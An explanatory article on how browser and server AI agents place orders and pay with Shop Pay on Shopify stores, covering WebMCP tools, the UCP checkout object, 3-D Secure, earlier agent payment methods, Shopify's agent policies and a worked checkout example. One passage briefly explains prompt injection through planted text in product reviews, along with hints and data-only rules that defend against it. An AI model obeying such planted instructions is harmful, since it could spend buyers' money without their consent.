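# Shop Pay as the payment method for AI agents on Shopify merchant sites

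## Shop Pay, browser agents and the standards that connect them

On 28 September 2026, Shopify, the Canadian company whose software runs online stores for other businesses, opened its checkout page to AI agents working in a shopper's browser. Loupia (2026) reported in *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur* that this included Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet for saved cards. The agent can change the details of the order and, once the buyer has confirmed, place it (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*).

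Shop Pay and the card system behind it long predate browser agents. Two recent specifications connect them to the agent. WebMCP lets a web page offer actions to an agent, and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) provides a common format for carts, checkouts and payments.

### What Shop Pay does

Shop Pay stores a buyer's cards and addresses and fills them in at any store that accepts it. Buyers give Shopify their details once, instead of typing a name, address, card number, expiry date and security code at each store as guests do. After that, the checkout only has to establish who is buying.

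Shopify first has to recognise the buyer. In Shopify's *Shop Component API*, a guide for merchants whose checkout runs on other software, the buyer either clicks a Shop Pay button or gives an email address that Shopify already knows. Either way, the buyer must then log in, typically with a short code sent to their phone, to see the cart with their saved details in place. Shop MCP, another Shopify service for shopping agents, has a similar rule, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026). Anyone can check out, but only signed-in shoppers get their saved addresses and Shop Pay.

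Shop Pay is the buyer's wallet, while Shopify Payments is the merchant's service for taking card payments and receiving the proceeds. A merchant with a Shopify store offers Shop Pay by using Shopify Payments. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Shopify Payments handled 65% of Shopify's sales volume in the third quarter of 2025, and that $29 billion went through Shop Pay, 67% more than a year before. In the first quarter of 2026, Shop Pay handled $35 billion, up 59% on the year, according to Digital Transactions' *AI Takes the Stage in Shopify's Latest POS Platform Update* (2026), which implies about $22 billion in early 2025. These figures measure spending rather than the number of shoppers, so frequent buyers count for far more than occasional ones.

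Part of Shop Pay's volume comes from outside Shopify's own stores. Digital Transactions dates the expansion to 2021, when Shopify extended Shop Pay to outside merchants selling on Facebook, Instagram and Google. Until spring 2026, other sites could add it only through Shopify's sales department.

### The parties to a card payment, and 3-D Secure

Four parties take part in an online card payment. The buyer provides the card. The merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale, receives the money and is responsible for refunds and disputes. A processor, often Shopify Payments on Shopify stores, sends the merchant's request over the card network. The issuing bank, which gave the buyer the card, approves or refuses the charge, normally within seconds. If the buyer later tells the bank they never made the purchase, the bank can take the money back, and the merchant has to prove that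 the buyer did make it or bear the loss.

An AI agent is not one of the four. It handles the order for the buyer, and under Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* the merchant is always the merchant of record. If an agent orders a sofa in the wrong colour, the refund is still between the buyer and the shop.

Anyone who has copied a card number can type it into a checkout, so the card networks introduced 3-D Secure to check that the buyer is the cardholder. During the payment, the merchant's side sends the issuing bank details of the order and the buyer's device, and the bank assesses the risk. Often the bank lets the payment through without involving the buyer. Otherwise it issues a challenge, in which the buyer enters a one-time code or approves the payment in the bank's app, and the result is sent with the payment request. After a successful check, the bank usually bears the loss if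 the payment was fraudulent, which gives merchants a financial reason to want the check. European law requires this sort of authentication for many online payments.

The challenge is meant to reach the cardholder in person. It would lose most of its value if an agent could answer it, so any scheme for agent payments needs a way to pause and ask the cardholder to respond.

### Agents in the browser and agents on a server

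*Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026), by Shopify engineer Yoav Weiss, describes three ways for an agent to use a shop. It can call the merchant's servers directly. It can embed part of the merchant's site, such as the checkout, inside its own app. Or it can work alongside the user in a real browser session on the merchant's own site, which Weiss calls co-browsing.

A browser agent is a co-browsing AI system, such as Google's Gemini in Chrome or Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. The browser may run on the buyer's laptop or in the cloud, and the agent may do most of the work in the background until it needs the buyer's attention.

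Such an agent acts on the cart that the buyer sees, and if the buyer has logged in to Shop Pay in that tab, the saved details are already available at checkout. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* rules out handing login credentials to the tools on the page. What each tool can do depends on the page, the session and the state of the checkout. Shopify does ask developers to sign the browser's requests with Web Bot Auth, which lets a site check who operates automated software.

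An agent on a server has no access to the buyer's session. It sends requests from its operator's machines and doesn't need to load the shop's pages. It therefore has to authenticate with an access token or a signed request, create a checkout, and include that checkout's identifier in later requests. To pay from a Shop Pay wallet, it needs a separate credential, which Shop Pay issues in place of the card number. When the buyer has to step in, the server agent must send them a link to the merchant's checkout, whereas a browser agent can wait while the buyer acts in the same tab.

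Shopify recommends the server route to developers who have a choice, because it does not depend on the buyer's browser. Weiss nevertheless calls co-browsing particularly important, because it lets merchants keep their branding and their direct relationship with the customer. Merchants are Shopify's paying clients, which may influence this view.

### How WebMCP works

Without help from the page, a browser agent has to interpret a layout made for people and simulate clicks and typing. WebMCP gives the page's developers another option. They write named functions, or tools, that an agent can call directly. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, Google's guide for developers, use a flight-booking site as one of their examples, and there the exchange would run as follows:

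1. The page registers a tool. Its code calls `registerTool` with a name (`book_flight`), a description in ordinary English, an input format and the function to run. The input format lists the fields, here a flight identifier and a number of passengers, and marks both as required.
2. The agent calls `getTools` and receives an alphabetical list of the available tools, each with its name, description and input format.
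3. The language model behind the agent compares the descriptions with the user's request, picks a tool and works out the values for its fields.
4. The agent calls `executeTool` with the tool and those values. The browser then runs the page's own function inside the page.
5. The function returns its result to the agent. The result can be structured data, so the agent has no need to take a screenshot and work out what changed.

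The list of tools belongs to the page, so it changes when the user moves to another page. The browser then fires a `toolchange` event, and the agent should request the list again. On a Shopify store, the shop's pages offer tools for searching the catalogue and managing the cart, and the checkout page registers its own set.

A page's developer can attach hints to a tool. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing. `untrustedContentHint` marks one whose result may contain text from strangers, such as product reviews, in which someone could have planted instructions for the agent (an attack known as prompt injection). `consequentialHint` marks actions with serious or irreversible effects, such as transferring money, so that the browser or the agent can require the user's confirmation first. The effect of these hints depends on the browser and the agent acting on them.

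The name WebMCP is somewhat misleading. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's protocol for connecting AI models to outside services. WebMCP borrows MCP's idea of tools with descriptions and input formats, but it is a browser feature and does not carry MCP messages.

### Where WebMCP stands

Engineers at Microsoft and Google published *WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan et al., 2025) on 13 August 2025. Its examples already included a `buyProduct` tool that opens a confirmation box and abandons the purchase if the user presses Cancel.

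The proposal then became a draft, *WebMCP*, in the Web Machine Learning Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. The draft carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. The feature's address in the browser has also changed, from `navigator.modelContext` in the original proposal to `document.modelContext` in the version that Shopify's documentation describes.

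Google's Chrome team released an early preview of WebMCP on 10 February 2026, according to the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group. An origin trial followed, in which individual sites can switch on an experimental feature for their visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) planned the trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimated general release in version 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP* lists a parallel trial in Edge that expires on 17 November 2026. By late August, before either trial had ended, OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products, as Southern (2026) reported in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. Shopify's checkout tools therefore reached shoppers through a browser feature that its developers still labelled experimental.

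Apple's WebKit team, which builds Safari's browser engine, formally opposed the proposal on 11 June 2026, according to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (Osman, 2026). The team's main argument, which Hidde quotes in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, is that if an agent struggles with a page, the page's own markup is deficient, and repairing it would also help people who use screen readers. A second description for agents would not bring the promised reliability either, because the model still has to choose a tool by reading a description in natural language, and nothing guarantees that the tool does what the description promises.

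The proposal's supporters answered in the public review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a panel that examines new web features. In W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Google's Dominic Farolino points out that Apple's own Siri operates Mac applications through declared actions very like WebMCP's tools, even though those applications are already well marked up. Weiss argues in the same review that no fixed set of markup could cover in advance everything a store needs, from showing one variant of a product to searching the shop's policies. Farolino also cites about 172 million registrations of tools written in code during the Chrome trial, compared with about 20,000 made by annotating ordinary web forms. These figures are evidence of what developers have deployed, though a few large platforms could account for most of the registrations. They have little bearing on whether better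 markup would have worked.

The TAG published interim comments on 26 October but had not yet reached a verdict. It accepted that agents using ordinary pages can be slow, brittle and expensive, and that WebMCP addresses this. It also worried about a "web for agents" that people could no longer use in the normal way, and noted that users might not know which tools a page offers without asking the agent. Osman reports that a reviewer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, proposed a neutral position in June. In October, Farolino described joint work on changes that might win Mozilla's support.

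The complaint about unreliable tool descriptions applies less to Shop Pay purchases than to the open web, because Shopify supplies the checkout tools and a dishonest merchant cannot easily mislabel them. Merchants still supply text that appears in the results, and Shopify tells developers to treat that text as data, never as instructions.

The split between browser makers matters more for reach, since only browsers built on Google's Chromium code support agents calling the tools. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) gives browser shares for New Zealand in September 2026. Chrome had 56.8%, Edge 9.3%, Samsung Internet 3.2% and Opera 1.2%, for a Chromium total of 70.5%. Safari had 24.3% and Firefox 3.6%. The share of shoppers who have an agent in their browser is surely far smaller than 70%, though a Safari user could still use an agent that runs a Chromium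 browser in the cloud.

### The UCP checkout

WebMCP defines how an agent calls a tool, and the page determines what the tool returns. Shopify's checkout uses the format from UCP, which Shopify developed with Google. The version published in January (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026) lists five operations for an agent on a server: create, read, update, complete and cancel a checkout. Newer versions have followed, and Shopify has announced that its storefronts support the one dated 25 August 2026.

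All five operations work on a single record, the checkout object. It holds the items, the currency, the totals, the buyer's details and the means of payment, together with a status and a list of messages about anything that needs attention. The merchant's system sets the status, and the agent reads it to find out what has to happen next. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* defines six values:

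| Status | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Information is missing or wrong, for example an invalid phone number | The agent tries to correct it |
| `requires_escalation` | The merchant needs the buyer to supply or approve something | The buyer acts on the merchant's page |
| `ready_for_complete` | The checkout has all the information it needs | The agent can request the order |
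| `complete_in_progress` | The merchant has accepted the request and is processing it | The agent waits and checks again |
| `completed` | The order exists | Nothing further |
| `canceled` | The session is invalid or has expired | The agent starts a new checkout if the buyer still wants one |

Escalation has two causes, and the messages show which one applies. Sometimes the merchant needs information that its interface for agents cannot collect, such as a choice of delivery window. In other cases the information is complete, but a rule requires the buyer's own approval. The specification gives the example of a shop that requires additional verification for orders over $500. The agent should fix whatever it can before handing the checkout over to the buyer through a link named `continue_url`.

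The `ready_for_complete` status describes the data in the checkout and does not establish the buyer's consent to the purchase. The specification generally requires the user to finalise the checkout by hand in a trusted interface, unless the two sides support an extension for AP2 mandates, which are signed records of what the buyer has authorised an agent to do.

A merchant may list a logged-in buyer's saved cards in the object without their numbers. Each card appears as an identifier with enough detail for the buyer to recognise it. When the buyer selects one, the merchant's server turns the identifier back into a chargeable card, so the number never has to pass through the agent. Under the specification, however, an agent should not assume it can charge a listed card immediately, because the merchant may still need to collect further credentials.

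Shopify uses this same object for agents on servers (Checkout MCP) and agents in the browser (Checkout WebMCP). Developers can therefore reuse the code that reads a checkout, and a merchant's requirement for buyer approval takes the same form in both settings. According to Weiss, a structured checkout object also helps with payment because many merchants require explicit input or consent from the buyer before a sale can go through. The object gives agents an agreed signal for that requirement, which they lack when they simulate clicks.

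In the browser version, the checkout is already open when the agent starts work, so the agent doesn't need to create one. It also has no tool for cancelling the checkout, and the status never becomes `canceled`. Escalation is also shorter in the browser. The buyer logs in to Shop Pay, answers a payment challenge or reviews the order on the page they already have open, and the agent then refreshes its list of tools and reads the checkout again.

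## How agents paid before September 2026

Online checkout forms are designed for cardholders to fill in themselves, so agents had no accepted way to pay for the products they found. Developers improvised methods that overlapped in time and differed mainly in who held the card details and who placed the order.

### Typing card details into the page

Browser automation came first because it needed no cooperation from the shop. The agent reads the checkout page from its code or from screenshots, fills in the form and clicks through the steps as a person would. It can get the card details in several ways:

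- The buyer tells the agent the card number. The number then passes through the AI company's systems and may stay in the conversation's history.
- The buyer's browser has saved the card and fills it in, usually after the buyer unlocks the device or enters the security code again.
- The shop already has the card on file, so the agent only needs a browser in which the buyer has logged in to that shop.

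In each case the agent can place the order itself. The merchant then receives an order that looks like any other from that customer, with no record of whether the buyer saw the total. A return may be enough if the agent chose the wrong size, but if the buyer disputes the charge, the bank will ask whether the cardholder made the purchase, which is hard to answer when an agent placed the order.

The method was also unreliable. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) calls reading a page's code and simulating clicks slow and error-prone. Shopify was promoting its own alternative at the time, but the W3C's reviewers reached a similar view of agents on ordinary pages. Checkouts are among the harder pages to automate. The card fields often sit in a separate frame that the payment processor supplies, and the total can change once the buyer enters an address. A 3-D Secure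 challenge may then stop the agent altogether.

Both large companies and start-ups tried the approach. Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) mentions that Amazon was testing a "buy-for-me" feature, which bought items for its customers from other companies' websites. Amazon already had the customer's card on file. The customer confirmed the order in Amazon's app, and Amazon's software completed the purchase on the other site.

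### Giving the buyer control at payment

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, had a more cautious design, in which the agent shopped but left the card details to the user. Etsy, Instacart and eBay were among the first companies involved, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Operator controlled a browser in the cloud. When it reached a login or payment form, it prompted the user to take over, and OpenAI said it did not record what the user typed then. OpenAI also trained Operator to get the user's approval before submitting an order.

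The card number stayed out of the conversation, but the buyer had to be available at the right moment. A cloud browser also starts without the buyer's saved cards, so the buyer often had to type the number into a remote window. An agent running in the buyer's own browser avoids this.

Both kinds of agent had to infer from the page layout and button wording whether the next click would spend money. This is easy enough when the page shows an empty card form, but harder when the shop has the card on file and a single click places the order.

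### Virtual cards and agent tokens

Buyers who did not want to give an agent their real card number could give it a virtual one created by a card issuer. The issuer can cap the amount, restrict the number to one merchant or cancel it after a single payment. The agent typed the number into the normal payment form, and the shop charged it like any other card.

With a capped card, the agent holds the card details and places the order, but a thief who obtained the number could do little with it. The cap protects only against large errors. A $60 limit blocks a $600 purchase but not the wrong pair of shoes at $55. The buyer also has to set the limit somewhat above the expected price, because delivery charges and tax often appear late in the checkout. The agent still has to complete a checkout form designed for people.

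Stripe opened its Link wallet to agents in 2026. According to eCommerce Fastlane's *Stripe Sessions 2026*, Link has more than 250 million users. Users can let an agent pay for them, subject to spending approvals, and the agent never handles their card details. The main attraction is that agents can pay at existing websites without waiting for each merchant to adopt a new protocol.

The card networks built agent payments into their own systems. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal quickly offered services that AI platforms could use for autonomous payments, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases*. The networks mainly use a token, a substitute for the card number that only the network can turn back into the real one. The network can tie a token to a particular agent and to conditions the cardholder has approved. Unlike an ordinary virtual card, such a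 token can also show the bank that an agent is involved.

American Express followed in April 2026 with ACE, a platform described in Mastercard's developer guide *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*. Cardholders use the Amex app to link a card to a specific agent, and can later see all their linked agents and review outstanding purchases. American Express also records what the cardholder intended to buy and gives merchants signals for checking the transaction. That record helps with the dispute problem because it is evidence of what the buyer wanted, separate from the order itself.

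Such a scheme works only if the cardholder's bank, the agent's developer and the merchant's payment processor all support it. It covers only the payment, so the agent still needs some way to choose a delivery option and find out the total.

### Shopify's 2025 rule for "buy-for-me" agents

The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that many experimental start-ups had built automated purchasing on top of Shopify stores. In July 2025, Shopify responded by adding text to its stores' robots.txt files, which are public files listing the pages that automated visitors may fetch. Compliance with these files is voluntary. The new text appeared at stores including Alo Yoga, Allbirds and Brooklinen. Johnny Herge, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, first pointed out the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025).

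The text began "Checkouts are for humans" and ruled out automated scraping, "buy-for-me" agents and "any end-to-end flow that completes payment without a final review step". Developers with a legitimate integration had to use Checkout Kit, Shopify's software for displaying a merchant's checkout inside another app.

The wording is ambiguous. If the condition about review applies to the whole list, Shopify allowed "buy-for-me" agents that showed the buyer the order before paying, but if it applies only to the last item, Shopify banned all such agents. Retail TouchPoints quotes the phrase as "final human review step", while Modern Retail and Shopifreaks omit "human". Even without that word, the opening sentence suggests that Shopify meant review by a person.

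Ilya Grigorik, a senior Shopify engineer, played down the robots.txt change in a post on X. He wrote that it neither added nor removed any rules for bots, and that Shopify had only added a comment for curious humans with a pointer to Checkout Kit. He was technically right, since conventional crawlers skip comments in robots.txt and the text blocked nobody. Kaziukėnas read it as a message to developers that Shopify expected them to automate its checkouts and did not want them to. Both accounts can be true, because a comment can state a policy without enforcing it. Merchants could in theory replace the default file with their own.

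### Links to a prepared checkout

Checkout Kit, which Shopify recommended instead, is one of the methods in which the agent prepares the order and the buyer pays on the merchant's own checkout. By November 2025, Shopify offered approved agents a Universal Cart to use with it. The cart supplied a web address for the merchant's checkout, and Checkout Kit opened that address inside the agent's app, with some of the agent's branding.

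By April 2026 agents could take the same approach through UCP. Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* describes an agent that adds items to a cart over several turns of conversation, estimates the total and converts the cart into a checkout when the buyer is ready. The agent then sends the buyer to the merchant's site to pay. The accompanying tutorial, *Finish checkout with Checkout MCP*, shows developers how to handle this step. Only agents that Shopify had given a higher level of trust could complete the checkout directly.

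Shopify also published the Shop skill, a set of instructions that connects personal agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes to a buyer's Shop account. By default, the agent prepares a checkout with the buyer's name, contact details, delivery address and items, according to Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents*. The buyer then reviews the checkout and pays through a link. Buyers can instead choose to let the agent pay within a spending limit. The agent cannot see their card details in either case.

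Links solved the consent problem simply. The card details stayed in the merchant's checkout or the buyer's wallet, and the buyer pressed the final button with the total on the screen. But the agent's help ended at the link, so a buyer who then noticed an expensive delivery option had to change it by hand or return to the conversation and ask for a new checkout.

In *🚨 Breaking 🚨 Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*, nekuda explains that an agent working from a chat app built its own cart on Shopify's servers, separate from any cart the shopper had already started in their browser. The company makes a shopping agent for Chrome, so it has an interest in how browser agents compare with chat-app agents, but its description matches Shopify's documentation.

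### Instant Checkout

OpenAI tried to remove the handover. On 29 September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from American Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. More than a million Shopify merchants were to follow. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) reported that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week.

A purchase went as follows:

1. The user asked for a product, and ChatGPT showed some options. Those that supported Instant Checkout had a "Buy" button.
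2. The user tapped the button and confirmed the order, delivery and payment details. ChatGPT subscribers could use the card with which they already paid OpenAI, and other cards and express payment methods also worked.
3. ChatGPT sent the order to the merchant's system through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that OpenAI had developed with Stripe.
4. The merchant accepted or declined the order and charged the buyer through its usual payment provider.
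5. The merchant shipped the goods and dealt with any returns, as the merchant of record.

The payment used an encrypted token that worked only for a specific merchant and amount. These limits were tighter than a typical virtual card's because the buyer had already confirmed the total, so OpenAI didn't have to allow for a higher charge. Merchants that used Stripe could turn on these payments with very little code. Others could accept Stripe's tokens or adopt the protocol's own payment specification while keeping their existing processor. Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale.

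The buyer still approved every purchase, but on OpenAI's screen instead of the shop's. In the Shopify pilot, Shopify Payments handled the money and orders went through the merchant's normal systems, according to Digiday's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts*. These purchases bypassed the merchant's checkout page, including any loyalty points or product suggestions it offered there.

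The first version of Instant Checkout also let shoppers buy only one item at a time, though OpenAI planned to add larger carts later. That limit suited a gift from Etsy better than a supermarket order. Walmart (2025) announced in October that it would sell through Instant Checkout, and gave the examples of planning meals and restocking household essentials, which usually mean buying several items.

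### The return to the merchant's checkout

In September 2025, Shopify promised sales in ChatGPT with "no links or redirects", according to Digital Commerce 360. That plan lasted about six months. In March 2026, Shopify emailed its merchants that buyers would soon be able to "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". Digiday reported that OpenAI told Modern Retail this did not mean Instant Checkout. Buyers would find products in the conversation and pay on the merchant's own store, which would open in a browser inside the ChatGPT phone app or in a separate tab on a computer.

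OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*, published on 24 March 2026, said that the initial version of Instant Checkout had not offered enough flexibility, so merchants could now use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. OpenAI did not say what merchants had been unable to do, but Walmart's replacement gives some indication. It was an app inside ChatGPT that supported account linking and Walmart's own loyalty scheme and payment system.

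Daniel Danker, the executive in charge of Walmart's AI products, told WIRED that the conversion rate for purchases completed inside ChatGPT was one-third of the rate for those that redirected to Walmart's website. Axios reported his comparison in *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

Danker compared buying in the chat with buying through a link to Walmart's site. The comparison left out people who went to Walmart directly, many of whom would already have known what they wanted. This makes it narrower and more useful than the claim people sometimes shorten it to, that ChatGPT sold three times worse than Walmart's website.

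Danker's result is weak evidence about why shoppers held back. He gave no underlying rates or numbers of shoppers, and did not describe a randomised test. The products on sale in the chat may have differed from those that required a visit to the site. Shoppers may have distrusted the chat, or they may have wanted to buy several items and use their usual Walmart account. Danker was also promoting Sparky, Walmart's own assistant, which the company was about to place inside ChatGPT. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, because Walmart had publicly backed Instant Checkout and had little reason to invent a failure.

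After the announcement, OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout, which let buyers pay in the chat, for approved partners, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. Gap took the opposite approach to Walmart and let shoppers buy its products directly in Google's Gemini. But ChatGPT purchases from Shopify merchants now ended at an ordinary Shopify checkout, where buyers could log in to Shop Pay and use a saved card.

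### From robots.txt to agents.md

Shopify's written policy on agents changed soon afterwards. In May 2026, Shopify began publishing a file called agents.md on every store without emailing merchants about it, according to Shero's *Guide to llms.txt and agents.md for eCommerce in 2027*. Shopify's *agents.md.liquid* defines the file as the main description of a store for agents, including how to buy from it.

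Standards Manual's copy of *Agent Instructions* lists the steps from searching the catalogue to completing the checkout. Its rule "Checkout requires human approval" means that agents need the buyer's explicit consent before they pay. The 2025 text had told agents to stay out of the checkout, whereas this version explained how to use it but still required a person's agreement.

By June, Shopify was trying to attract the agents it had earlier warned off. The *Agent Instructions* for Girton College Shop, a Cambridge college's online store, recommend the Shop skill to "buy-for-me" agents. The agency Shrymp Commerce had partly customised the *Agent Instructions* at greenmeup.de, a German store. That file tells an agent that cannot get the buyer's approval at the moment of payment to install the skill and pay through Shop Pay instead. This fits the Shop app's spending limits, which let the buyer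 give permission in advance.

On 1 December 2026, Shero checked the default file at Allbirds, one of the stores where the 2025 text had appeared. The file required the buyer's authorisation before any order. This is looser than requiring a final review, because a buyer can authorise a purchase without seeing the finished order.

In practice, agents.md replaced the robots.txt comment, though Shopify does not seem to have announced that it was withdrawing the comment. The new file works only if agents read it. Shopify serves the same text by default as llms.txt, a similar kind of file, and Shero cites data from the search-analytics company Ahrefs in which 97% of llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. That figure covers websites in general, and shopping agents may look for agents.md more often.

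### The storefront tools of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Shopify announced WebMCP tools for its storefronts, which gave browser agents an alternative to simulated clicks. Before the announcement, nekuda had found the tools by hand on stores including Reebok, Steve Madden and Fenty Beauty. Stores built with Shopify's standard theme system received the tools automatically, but merchants that ran their own storefront software on Shopify's Hydrogen framework had to update it themselves.

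There were ten tools. Shopify's *WebMCP tools* describes what each one does:

| Purpose | Tools | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding products | `search_catalog`, `browse_store`, `get_product`, `show_variant` | Search the store, check prices and stock, and open a product page with the right colour or size selected |
| Managing the cart | `get_cart`, `update_cart`, `cancel_cart` | Read the cart, change its contents or empty it |
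| Checkout and past orders | `proceed_to_checkout`, `manage_orders` | Take the shopper to the checkout or to their order history |
| Store information | `search_shop_policies_and_faqs` | Answer questions about matters such as returns and delivery |

The tools act on the shopper's own cart, so there is no second cart to track, and a theme that normally slides the cart open after a change also does so when the agent makes the change. When a request to `update_cart` is ambiguous, the tool leaves the cart unchanged and returns a list of options so the agent can ask which item the shopper meant.

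In the early version, every page of a store offered the same ten tools, and nekuda found that some of them failed on certain pages as a result. It thought the uniform set was a sensible choice for a first release because Shopify could maintain it across a very large number of stores.

None of the ten storefront tools could make a payment. `proceed_to_checkout` checked that the cart wasn't empty and then took the shopper to the checkout page. The storefront tools no longer applied there, and Shopify had not yet provided others, so the agent had no tool for reading the total, choosing a delivery method or placing the order. It could go back to simulating clicks, with the problems that involved, or leave the shopper to finish the purchase by hand.

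## September 2026: how a browser agent pays with saved Shop Pay details

On 28 September 2026, nearly eight weeks after announcing the storefront tools, Shopify added tools to the checkout page. They let an agent in the buyer's browser read the checkout, change it and place the order without simulating clicks.

### The launch

Shopify announced the feature in its developer changelog under the title "WebMCP support for checkout". Gil Greenberg, a product manager on Shopify's agentic commerce team, promoted it in the press.

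The launch covered all of Shopify's online stores at once. McSaveney quotes Shopify as saying the tools "don't expose a new API or require merchant configuration". Merchants had nothing to install because Shopify runs the checkout page. Buyers should find tools at the checkout even if they arrive from a Hydrogen store that never updated its software for the storefront tools.

24matins' *Les agents IA passent à la caisse sur Shopify* (2026) listed three new tools: one to read the checkout, one to change it and one to place the order. With them, an agent could correct a delivery address, change the shipping option or apply a discount code, then complete the purchase once the shopper agreed.

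On 21 September, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced a partnership to let Muse, Meta's personal agent, check out with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores. The timing drew attention because, as McSaveney reports, Amazon began blocking Muse from its store the same day.

The September launch gave the agent a reliable way to operate the checkout page while the buyer was logged in. It did not create a new way to move money, since Shop Pay already stored the card and the page could already charge it.

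### The tools on the checkout page

By late November 2026, Shopify listed five tools for the checkout page:

| Tool | What it does | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| `get_checkout` | Reads the current checkout, or the receipt after the purchase | Eligible checkouts and the "Thank you" page |
| `update_checkout` | Replaces contact details, delivery, discount codes, payment and any extra fields the store requires | Eligible checkouts |
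| `complete_checkout` | Places the order after the buyer confirms it | Eligible checkouts |
| `navigate_checkout` | Moves forward or back one step | Eligible checkouts spread over three pages |
| `navigate_to_storefront` | Leaves the checkout and returns the tab to the shop | Eligible checkouts, if the merchant has an online storefront |

None of these tools asks the agent which checkout it means. They always act on the one open in the tab.

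The agent sends its input as a string of JSON, a text format for structured data. Some developers passed an ordinary JavaScript object instead, which fails in Chrome 153. Shopify says support for objects is planned from Chrome 155. The first three tools return the UCP checkout object described earlier, or an error object if the call fails. If the tab moves to another page before the result arrives, the agent receives `null`, an empty value, but the action may still have succeeded.

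### From the cart to the checkout

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for a cotton sweater that costs $89.00. The buyer has a code for 10% off the goods and wants the $6.00 delivery option. They have a card saved in Shop Pay but have not logged in on this browser. The sweater and its price come from Universal Commerce Protocol samples in Shopify's developer documentation. The code and delivery charge are made up, and the example ignores tax.

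After adding the sweater to the cart with the storefront tools, the agent calls `proceed_to_checkout`. It doesn't have to send the item or price, because the tool uses the buyer's current cart. The tab moves to the checkout, where the buyer sees the sweater in the order summary. The agent may get only `null` back because the page has changed. The card number is still in the buyer's wallet on Shopify's servers and hasn't been used yet.

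The agent then requests the list of tools again, which changes nothing on the buyer's screen. On an eligible checkout, the new list contains checkout tools instead of the storefront ones. Shopify tells developers to let the buyer finish the purchase on the page if the list contains no checkout tools.

In this case the tools are available, so the agent calls `get_checkout`, which returns the items, totals, status and any messages about missing information. Prices are in cents, so the sweater appears as 8900. The status is `incomplete` because the checkout has no delivery address. In Universal Commerce Protocol samples, Shopify reports this problem with the code `missing_shipping_address`, an explanation in plain English and a pointer to the part of the object that needs the address. The agent can use the code to decide what to do and the explanation to tell the buyer what is missing. The buyer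 sees the same checkout page as before.

### Filling in the checkout

The agent's first call to `update_checkout` contains the buyer's email address, delivery address and discount code. The page checks them with the same rules it applies to details a person types. If the postcode doesn't match the city, the agent gets an error that it can correct or raise with the buyer. Otherwise it receives the updated checkout, and the buyer sees the address and an $8.90 discount appear in the tab.

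The agent uses a second update to select the $6.00 delivery option. The total is now:

$89.00 − $8.90 + $6.00 = $86.10

The checkout object lists the $86.10 total as 8610. The discount applies only to the sweater. If it also covered delivery, the total would be $85.50. The merchant's checkout decides whether the code is valid and what it covers, so the agent should read the total from the response rather than rely on its own arithmetic.

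The price shown early in checkout can be well below the final price. Shopify's Universal Commerce Protocol samples include an order for two of these sweaters. Without an address, the order totals show only a subtotal of $178.00. With an address in Brooklyn, the checkout adds $5.00 for shipping and $14.66 in tax, for a total of $197.66. An agent that asked the buyer to approve the subtotal would have left out almost $20.

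Updates can also remove information by accident. In Checkout MCP, the version for agents on servers, each update replaces the whole checkout, so anything the agent leaves out is lost. Shopify also uses the word "replace" for the browser version, although that version accepts fewer fields. It is therefore safest for a browser agent to read the checkout first, change what it needs to and send back all the editable details. Otherwise, it could lose the discount code when it chooses a delivery option.

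Some orders need information that UCP has no standard field for. Shopify's example is the personal customs code that South Korea requires for parcels from abroad. The checkout object describes the extra field, the agent asks the buyer for the value, and the next update includes it. The value stays with the order as a read-only field.

None of these updates involves the card number. So far, the agent has worked with the buyer's name, contact details, address and purchase.

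### Logging in to Shop Pay and choosing a card

The buyer in the example now has to log in to Shop Pay on the checkout page while the agent waits. A buyer who had already logged in would skip this step.

After the login, the agent refreshes its list of tools and calls `get_checkout` again, because the order may have changed. Shop Pay can fill in a saved address that differs from the one the agent entered, which can change the delivery options and the price. If the buyer's saved address is their office in another state, the $6.00 delivery option may no longer be available, and the agent has to resolve this before continuing.

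The agent can now select Shop Pay as the payment method. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), each available payment option has an identifier, which the agent sends in the payment part of `update_checkout` to select that option. The response confirms the selection, and the buyer sees the chosen card on the page. The card number has still not left Shopify's servers. Under UCP rules, the identifier works only with the business that issued it, so someone who copied it could not use it at another shop.

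The agent may not always be able to choose between a buyer's saved cards. Shopify defines Shop Pay as a single type of payment instrument, and the UCP rules allow but do not require merchants to list the saved cards. An agent could therefore see one Shop Pay entry where the buyer sees a Visa and a Mastercard. The buyer would then have to change the card on the page, and the agent would read the checkout again.

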